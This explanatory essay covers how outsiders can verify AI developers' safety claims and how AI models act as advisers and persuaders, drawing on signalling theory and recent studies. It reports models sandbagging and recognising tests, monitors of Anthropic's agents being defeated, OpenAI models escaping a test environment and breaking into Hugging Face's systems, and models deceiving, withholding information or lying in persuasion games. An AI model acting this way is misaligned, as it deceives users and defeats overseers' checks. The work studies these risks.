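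The difficulty is greater when the tests concern a model's goals rather than its skills. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in a post that developers present these tests as more reliable than they are. Models can probably recognise when they are being tested, and they might deliberately do badly at a task. METR broadly accepts the developers' conclusions about current models, though with less confidence.

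### Whether rivals have reason to speak

AI developers can prove some of what their rivals hide. If they can buy access to a competitor's model, they can test it and publish its failures. The private testing on Chatbot Arena came to light in a similar way. Several of the researchers who exposed it, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models competed on the same site. They began to investigate when the site seemed to show Cohere's model to users less often than its rivals' models, and they disclosed this history in their paper. Their interest in the outcome doesn't change the fact that 27 versions were tested, but it is a reason to look closely at their choices about noise and comparisons, which Arena attacked.

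A rival has no such access to a developer's private tests, security or internal use of models. It also does not always want to expose what it knows. If every developer has the same weakness, a company that criticizes another invites questions about whether it is any better, as with the makers of heaters that give off gas. For example, none of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much the questions in its published tests overlapped with its training data, so any of them that raised the issue would have to answer for its own overlap.

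Suppliers and customers may also keep quiet. Nearly all the non-Chinese agents in the Cambridge index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and a company whose product depends on one of these models gains little by publicising the model's faults.

The same may be true of safety promises. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (WBUR, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. The institute gave no company a grade above C+. None of these four leading rivals is well placed to criticise the others for weakening commitments, since all have done it. Academics, non-profit groups and individual researchers have instead done much of the exposing, but they can usually see only what a developer has made public.

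### Letting evaluators inside

Outside evaluators could make a developer's claims verifiable if they saw the evidence themselves. Until recently, they mostly tested models before release, through the same kind of connection that customers use. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend giving evaluators roughly the access an employee has, including to staff, internal documents and the systems the developer uses to control its own AI agents.

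In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. In July and August METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They worked at OpenAI for six days but couldn't question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

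In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not others did the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give independent evaluators similar access. The value of both pledges depends on terms the companies have not yet settled.

If the developer decides when evaluators come, it can invite them when it expects a good result. If it can veto their report, readers will hear only about the successful visits. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to be present continuously and to publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive passages but not merely unfavourable ones, and the evaluators would say whether the missing passages affected their conclusions, so readers would know that something had been withheld.

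This works only if readers can trust the evaluators, who may depend on the developer for access, money or future work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered various subjects. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for how much access they had to the model, and 0.15 for how the developer had chosen and paid them, including possible conflicts of interest.

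### Plans and policies that can change

An evaluator can confirm that a result is genuine and still not know whether the developer chose the test because it expected that result. The developer could deal with this problem by publishing a fixed plan in advance, as medical researchers do when they register their trials. The plan would include the tests the developer will run, the number of attempts the model will get and the score that would trigger stronger safeguards.

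Anthropic's practice shows why companies need to fix the details in advance. It had planned to give its models ten attempts at each AI research task and explained why, but later reported results from a single attempt, which makes a model look less capable. It also warned that scores on one biology test had become too high for the test to rule out danger, but didn't repeat the warning when it reported on its next models. Stein-Perlman allows that companies may have good reasons for some such changes, which they could have given.

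Some test plans are too sensitive to publish. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting tests of AI models, suggests publishing a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the text of the plan. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, but if the developer later shows the plan to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the text. It also recommends that developers report tests of earlier versions whose results they didn't publish. A developer could still run the tests in secret and then register a plan that suits the results, so registration works best when evaluators are already inside the company.

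The leading developers publish longer-term plans, which they call safety frameworks. In a framework, a company states which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release without further protection and what it will do if a model reaches them. This resembles commitment in the theory, but the companies wrote these rules themselves and can rewrite them after seeing what their new models can do.

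In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced what happened to each commitment when developers revised their frameworks, and checked whether a reader could have learned this from the company's own account of the revision. An account passes if it includes the kind of commitment and the direction of the change. The table shows five revisions.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Changes the account fails to identify | Changes it does not mention at all |
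|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |

The first row is the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening promises that had applied regardless of what competitors did. Of the 86 changes, only four strengthened an existing commitment, and 26 were additions. Anthropic's explanation didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It had published a marked-up text showing every change for five other revisions, but not for this one, which was its largest.

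Across 12 revisions by seven companies, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Accounts of the revisions did not identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In one case, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its description of how much a model would have to speed up AI research to count as dangerous, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version label, though only two of the replacements were material.

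Zhu doesn't conclude that the companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write such accounts may just be more enthusiastic about what they have added. He designed the coding rules himself and applied them with the help of Claude, Anthropic's own model, and no other person independently checked the coding. Different models often disagreed about whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part, but agreed much more on whether it had mentioned the change at all. In these checks, the accounts still left out weakened promises at a higher rate.

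Readers may still learn something from a framework, because a company that abandons a public promise can expect criticism. But a reader who relies on last year's version, or only on the announcement of the new one, may think the company still makes promises it has dropped.

### What the laws require

A law can make a developer's silence easier to interpret. If the law requires every developer to publish something, one that doesn't is breaking it, and readers need not wonder whether the developer was just too busy. In September 2026, Zhu counted two places where safety frameworks had gained legal force, California and the European Union.

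California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, within 30 days of any material change, the new version with a justification. It doesn't directly require outside evaluation, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The same paper describes confidential quarterly reports to government, under both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, on catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

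Confidential reports make disclosure less risky, because competitors and would-be attackers don't see them. The public doesn't see them either, so it has to rely on the officials who do.

Illinois's SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, goes further on verification by requiring a large developer to publish a framework and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law. The audit could catch a developer that ignores its own framework. But if the developer has loosened the framework first, an auditor who works only from the current version will find nothing wrong.

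In the European Union, the detailed duties are in a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They must also review their frameworks at least once a year, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days with an account of how and why the framework changed. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

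Zhu argues that the Californian and European rules require the wrong thing, because a company can give an honest reason for a revision, such as greater flexibility, without listing the promises it has changed. Companies' accounts failed to identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions he studied from before California's SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five from after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, and most of these companies are also subject to European rules. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic's marked-up texts come close to this, although they don't show which changes matter.

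Most of these duties concern how developers say they will manage risk, and they leave developers considerable freedom over which tests to run. A stricter law might require developers to publish every result, but it would also have to specify what to test. Otherwise, developers could avoid bad news by testing less, as in Matthews and Postlewaite's model.

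## AI systems as advisers and persuaders

A developer writes a model's system card once, but the model may answer millions of questions from people who can't check everything it tells them. If the goals of the model or its developer differ from the user's, the user is a receiver who has to decide how much to trust the model's answers.

### Cheap talk or commitment?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the right model for an AI adviser, because it answers after seeing the facts and can't bind itself to a rule that outsiders could verify. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) instead assume commitment in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. The developer fixes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, before any user asks a question. Users can then learn the rule from the model's past answers to them and others.

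Cheap talk fits a model in a single conversation, because the model has the facts before it generates its answer. Bayesian persuasion is closer to the developer's position. The developer sets the weights before knowing what users will ask, much as the prosecutor in the standard example orders an investigation before knowing what it will find. But the prosecutor's choice helps him only because the judge knows which investigation he ordered, and few users know what rule a model follows.

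Testers can learn some of how an AI adviser behaves by sampling its answers. Suppose a tester describes 200 unsafe products to a shopping assistant, each in a fresh conversation, and the assistant recommends 50 of them. The tester can then estimate how often it recommends unsafe products, and users can work out how much a recommendation should raise their confidence. Nobody could do this with a human adviser, who would remember the earlier questions.

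The estimate is useful only if the assistant behaves with users as it did in the tests. A developer may replace the model or change its instructions, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Suppose a user thinks there is a probability ρ that the assistant behaves as it did in the tests, and that otherwise it recommends every product. If one product in three is safe and ρ is below 1/2, she should ignore its recommendations, even if it never made a mistake in a test. Fréchette and colleagues' model gives the same threshold for a maker who can sometimes change his labels.

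### Whether a trained system wants anything

The economic models also assume that the sender has stable preferences and that the receiver knows them. Cheng and You acknowledge in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) that language models can make incoherent judgments and may not be fully goal-directed.

For the theory to apply, a model's behaviour must follow some goal closely enough for a receiver to predict it, but the model doesn't have to want things as a person does. If a developer trains an assistant to increase sales and it then favours expensive products, a user can treat it as she would a salesman. She can't do this if the assistant's behaviour changes with details of the situation that have nothing to do with sales.

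In most experiments, researchers avoid the problem by writing the model's goal into the prompt. The results therefore show how a model pursues an assigned goal, which may differ from how it behaves by default.

### Asking for the need plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the department head's problem from the budget example. They told each model the state, its own bias and both sides' payoffs, then asked it to write a message. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers collected 39,569 messages and measured how much the messages revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for the exact state. The averages leave out Llama, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages.

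| Bias, in the budget example's dollars | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| $40,000 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| $80,000 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| $120,000 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically stated the true need plus their bias. With a bias of $80,000, a model whose project needed $300,000 would state a need of $380,000. The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the models to maximize their payoff or to be honest.

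Level-1 senders exaggerate in this way in level-k models of human play, and the behavior is not an equilibrium. The receiver in this study was a statistical procedure researchers fitted to each AI model's messages, so it subtracted the bias and the AI models gained nothing by exaggerating. A person who took the request at face value would approve $380,000, the amount the sender wants.

The researchers then told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. The reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the others almost never did. The formula is standard, so the reasoning models may have remembered it instead of working it out, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. To check whether the models were just following the number in the prompt, the researchers also gave them a number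 that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named the true intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages, but no other model did so in more than 2%.

Even the models that could find the equilibrium didn't use it unless prompted. Using it wouldn't have helped them, because a vague sender loses accuracy and gains nothing when the receiver adapts to whatever the sender does. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore don't claim that the models are honest, and they want to repeat the experiment in a setting where vagueness benefits the sender.

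In their first analysis, they missed the intervals and treated the 7 in a message such as "Interval 7" as an amount. As a result, they rated some of GPT-5.5's most precise messages as nearly worthless. They found the mistake by checking the text of the messages.

### When only some claims can be checked

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses job applications, insurance claims and used cars as settings for a game in which the receiver can verify some facts but must take others on trust. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts, half of which are checkable. Each claim slightly reduces the sender's payoff, and a lie exposed by a check reduces it by much more. The receiver can make only a few checks, each of which reduces its own payoff, and then estimates all the facts.

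Five models played each other in both roles. These are their average results in the games with 12 facts.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of its checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
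| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the better senders are mostly the worse receivers. The evidence is weak, because it comes from only five models and rests mostly on Kimi and Gemini. The last two columns suggest a simpler account of the receivers, which were almost equally accurate and differed mainly in how much they spent on checking. When the researchers told Grok which claims the most successful receivers had checked and how much those receivers had spent, its checking costs in the games with 24 facts fell by 19%, with no loss of accuracy.

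Kimi freely invented and exaggerated facts, which worked well with 12 facts but less well with 24, where receivers caught it more often. GPT-4.1 mini told no lies, but it left out more than half of what mattered to its payoff.

Receivers hardly penalized omissions. In the games with 24 facts, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini on average treated a missing fact as about as favourable as they would have before the sender disclosed anything. People in disclosure experiments also tend to judge undisclosed facts too favourably, though senders in these games had an innocent reason to omit some facts, because making claims reduced their payoff.

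For one pair of models, the researchers also varied what the receiver could check. When it could check nothing and claims were free, the sender lied and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about any fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were least accurate in the first version and most accurate in the second.

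### Persuasion without a known truth

Cheng and You measured how far one model could move another's opinion. They took 475 claims from collections of human debates and asked a sender to win support for each. The receiver, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, rated its position from 1 to 7.

DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive sender, raised Llama's support by 0.23 points with a single message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. The corresponding increases were 0.14 and 1.04 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 0.06 and 0.62 points for GPT-4o. The receiver mattered even more than the sender. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral 7B, another small model, by 1.48 points. Even a sender with only 3 billion parameters moved Mistral by 1.21 points, about five times as much as a single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

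Training can make a model more persuasive. Cheng and You rewarded the 3-billion-parameter model whenever it won support from Llama, and its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Its gain against Mistral also rose, from 1.34 to 1.67, although it had not trained against Mistral, so the improvement was not specific to Llama.

They describe the setting as Bayesian persuasion, but the sender in training sees the state before it writes and doesn't announce a rule, so its messages are closer to cheap talk. Its reward also doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, which makes it like the salesman with one product, whose praise a rational buyer ignores.

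The receivers may have changed position because the messages contained arguments they could judge for themselves, or because they were too trusting. Ratings from 45 people who read 149 of the conversations suggested that the receivers changed position by reasonable amounts. But the study measured movement towards the claim rather than towards the truth, so it can't show whether persuasion left the receivers better informed.

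### Honest warnings that receivers doubt

A receiver can also trust too little. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents in a simulated world have to choose among four rooms. Three contain food, and the fourth is a "death room". An agent gets 2 points for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing it with one other agent, nothing if three or more share it, and −1 for entering the death room. One agent knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has been told.

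Eight models took turns as the informed agent, for 49 games each. Casey and colleagues classified the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of the 392 games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Their definition of deception is broad and includes withholding information. Grok mostly withheld information, while the two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent. Only one game was categorised under false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own information, so most of this behaviour was, in Sobel's terms, deception without lying.

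Honest warnings helped the other agents surprisingly little. When the informed agent openly named the death room, at least one other agent still entered it in 81% of games, compared with 95% of the other games. Among agents that received an honest warning, 44% of those that voiced doubts entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. The doubts may not have caused the difference, but they were reasonable, since an agent that wants a food room to itself has a reason to give the same warning about it.

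The researchers then told every agent that one of them knew the answer, without saying which. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate fell from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. Receivers also believed the warnings. Another agent entered the death room in only 1 of the 229 games in which the informed agent was honest.

Dye's model of uninformed managers helps explain the change. If nobody knows that a sender has information, its silence reveals nothing. Once the agents knew that somebody was informed, they could ask who it was, and the informed agent had to admit it or lie. The number of games categorized as involving false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those 42 the agent denied having the information. Grok accounted for 28 of the 42.

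How an agent phrases a warning may also matter. In a separate set of games, Qwen3.6-27B was the informed agent and deceived the others in 86% of them. Strengthening a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with honesty cut deception to 0% at its strongest setting, and giving the model extra training instead cut it to 6%. The model with the strengthened pattern gave longer warnings, which only 4% of receivers questioned. The retrained model gave short warnings, which 37% questioned, and another agent still entered the death room in 22% of the retrained model's games.

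### What prompted games can tell us about real use

Claude Sonnet 5 played both the budget game and the death-room game. In the budget game, the models revealed almost everything they knew. In the death-room game, Sonnet behaved deceptively in 59% of games and mixed honesty with deception in another 24%. A single honesty score for Sonnet would have hidden this difference in behavior. The games differ in many ways, including that Sonnet had to send a message about a number in the budget game, while in the death-room game it could stay silent and had rivals for the food.

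Some of these reactions look goal-directed. An agent has less to gain from silence once others know that somebody is informed, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have suddenly become honest without any change in its preferences. The results of another variation are harder to explain by concern for the other agents. When the researchers told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5's deception rate changed much, falling from 100% to 76%.

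The prompts also influence the models' behaviour, because Casey and colleagues told every agent to maximize its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. A model that sees the situation as a game may consider deception acceptable there but avoid it with a real customer. But a model that suspects an evaluation may hide behaviour it would show in ordinary use, so the true rates would be higher. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

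These experiments can therefore show that a model is able to deceive, or that a change in the rules affects how often it deceives, but not how often a medical or shopping assistant deceives its users. To find that out, researchers would have to test the assistant with its real instructions, on questions whose answers they already know.

### A sender that learns from its rewards

Some AI advisers learn from the results of their advice, so they don't need a prompt to give them a goal. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies such a sender in the Crawford and Sobel model. One example is a rental platform, such as Airbnb, that suggests prices to hosts.

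The sender is a simple learning program that keeps a table of estimated payoffs for each combination of state and message. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate for the current state, but sometimes tries another. After the receiver acts, the sender moves its estimate for that state and message towards the payoff it got. The receiver knows how the sender currently uses each message and responds as well as she can.

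If both sides have the same interests, the program learns to communicate even if it starts by babbling. Suppose it happens to use one word slightly more often when the need is high. The receiver then sets a slightly higher budget when she hears that word. The higher budget is better for both sides when the need is high, so the program learns to use the word even more often in that case. Calvano and colleagues prove that, with 21 possible states, any outcome the program settles on gives the two sides at least 98% of what perfect communication would.

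If the sender is biased, the program never settles. Calvano and colleagues show that it could settle only near an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium is stable if the bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states. Because the program keeps experimenting, the receiver never interprets its messages quite as the equilibrium requires, so the program keeps adjusting.

Suppose the possible needs run from $0 to $1 million in steps of $50,000, the bias is $100,000, and each need initially has its own word.

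1. When the need is $300,000, the sender wants $400,000, so it learns to use the word for $400,000.
2. That word now covers both needs, so the director responds to it with about $350,000. When the need is $400,000, the sender wants $500,000, so it moves to a higher word. The same thing happens at other needs.
3. Eventually the sender stops using the lowest word except in random experiments, which are equally likely at every need. The director therefore responds to it with the average need, $500,000.
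4. When the need is $400,000, $500,000 is exactly what the sender wants, so it adopts the abandoned word. Lower needs then start to imitate it, and the cycle continues.

Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an "escalator". The highest needs share one or a few messages throughout. The messages for lower needs keep changing their meaning, but at any moment they distinguish most needs from each other. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium, though this result is not a theorem.

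The gain depends on the director knowing what each word currently means. If she still used last month's meanings, she might approve $400,000 for a project that needed $300,000. Calvano and colleagues extend their results to receivers who learn faster than the sender, but they suspect that slower receivers would learn less and that communication might even collapse into babbling. Most occasional users of an AI adviser are probably slow in this sense. The program is also far simpler than a language model, and a language model usually doesn't change its weights after each answer.

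The director knows the program's rule, but this doesn't allow the program to commit to one. The program tries one message at a time, and she can't tell an experiment from an ordinary message, so she doesn't respond as she would to a new rule. The program therefore never learns the payoff from always reporting truthfully, which is the rule a biased sender able to commit would choose in this example.

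### Several misaligned advisers

A user who can't find an adviser that shares her goals may still do well with several whose biases cancel out. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems made by competing drug companies. Each system is built to help patients recover, but also to get her to prescribe its own company's drug.

Suppose one of two drugs, A or B, will cure a patient, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The right drug is worth 1 to the doctor and the wrong one 0. Company A's adviser shares this payoff but also gains 0.6 if the doctor prescribes A and loses 0.6 if the doctor prescribes B. For company B's adviser, the gain and loss are reversed. The average of the two advisers' payoffs therefore always equals the doctor's payoff.

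If neither adviser tells her anything useful and she always prescribes A, she gets 0.5 on average, adviser A gets 1.1 and adviser B gets −0.1. If B switches to telling her everything, she prescribes the right drug every time and B gets 1, so silence is not an equilibrium.

The general proof has the same structure:

- Any adviser could switch to full honesty. The doctor would then make the best decision, whichever adviser had switched.
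- In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so each one's payoff is at least what it would get if the doctor were fully informed.
- The same must be true of any weighted average of their payoffs. If some weighted average equals the doctor's own payoff, she must already be doing as well as she would with full information.

If the closest weighted average differs from her payoff by at most ε, apart from a constant, she can lose at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser, even if she doesn't know the weights.

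The theorem offers much less protection when the advisers share a bias. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, and both companies gain 0.6 from any prescription. No average of the companies' payoffs removes this bias. Even after adjusting by a constant, the closest average differs from the doctor's payoffs by 0.3, so she could lose as much as 0.6. Commercial AI systems could share a similar bias if they all profit when people use them more.

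Collina and colleagues tested whether averaging imperfect models helps. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its answers as a person's preferences. They then reworded its prompt in 100 ways to create imperfect copies. The best weighted average of the copies matched the original much better than any single copy did, and a test with film ratings gave a similar result. But errors from rewording a prompt are likely to cancel out, while errors from similar training data or similar business models may not. The researchers also compared models with people's answers to opinion polls, which is a more realistic test, and again a mixture of models matched people better than any single model could.

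The proof also requires commitment, in the sense that the doctor must know when adviser B has become honest. If she could only hear its claims, she would have no more reason to believe it than before, and it might gain nothing by becoming honest. The theorem also assumes that all the advisers have the same information, that any one of them could tell her everything she needs, and that they don't collude.

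In another version, the doctor tries each adviser, chooses the one that serves her best, and uses only that one from then on. Collina and colleagues prove that she then does nearly as well as she would with an aligned adviser. The proof does not assume that one adviser could tell her everything. She no longer has to combine several advisers' answers, but she has to be able to trust the trial to show how an adviser will behave later. An adviser that recognised the trial could be honest until she chose it and then start to favour its own company's drug.
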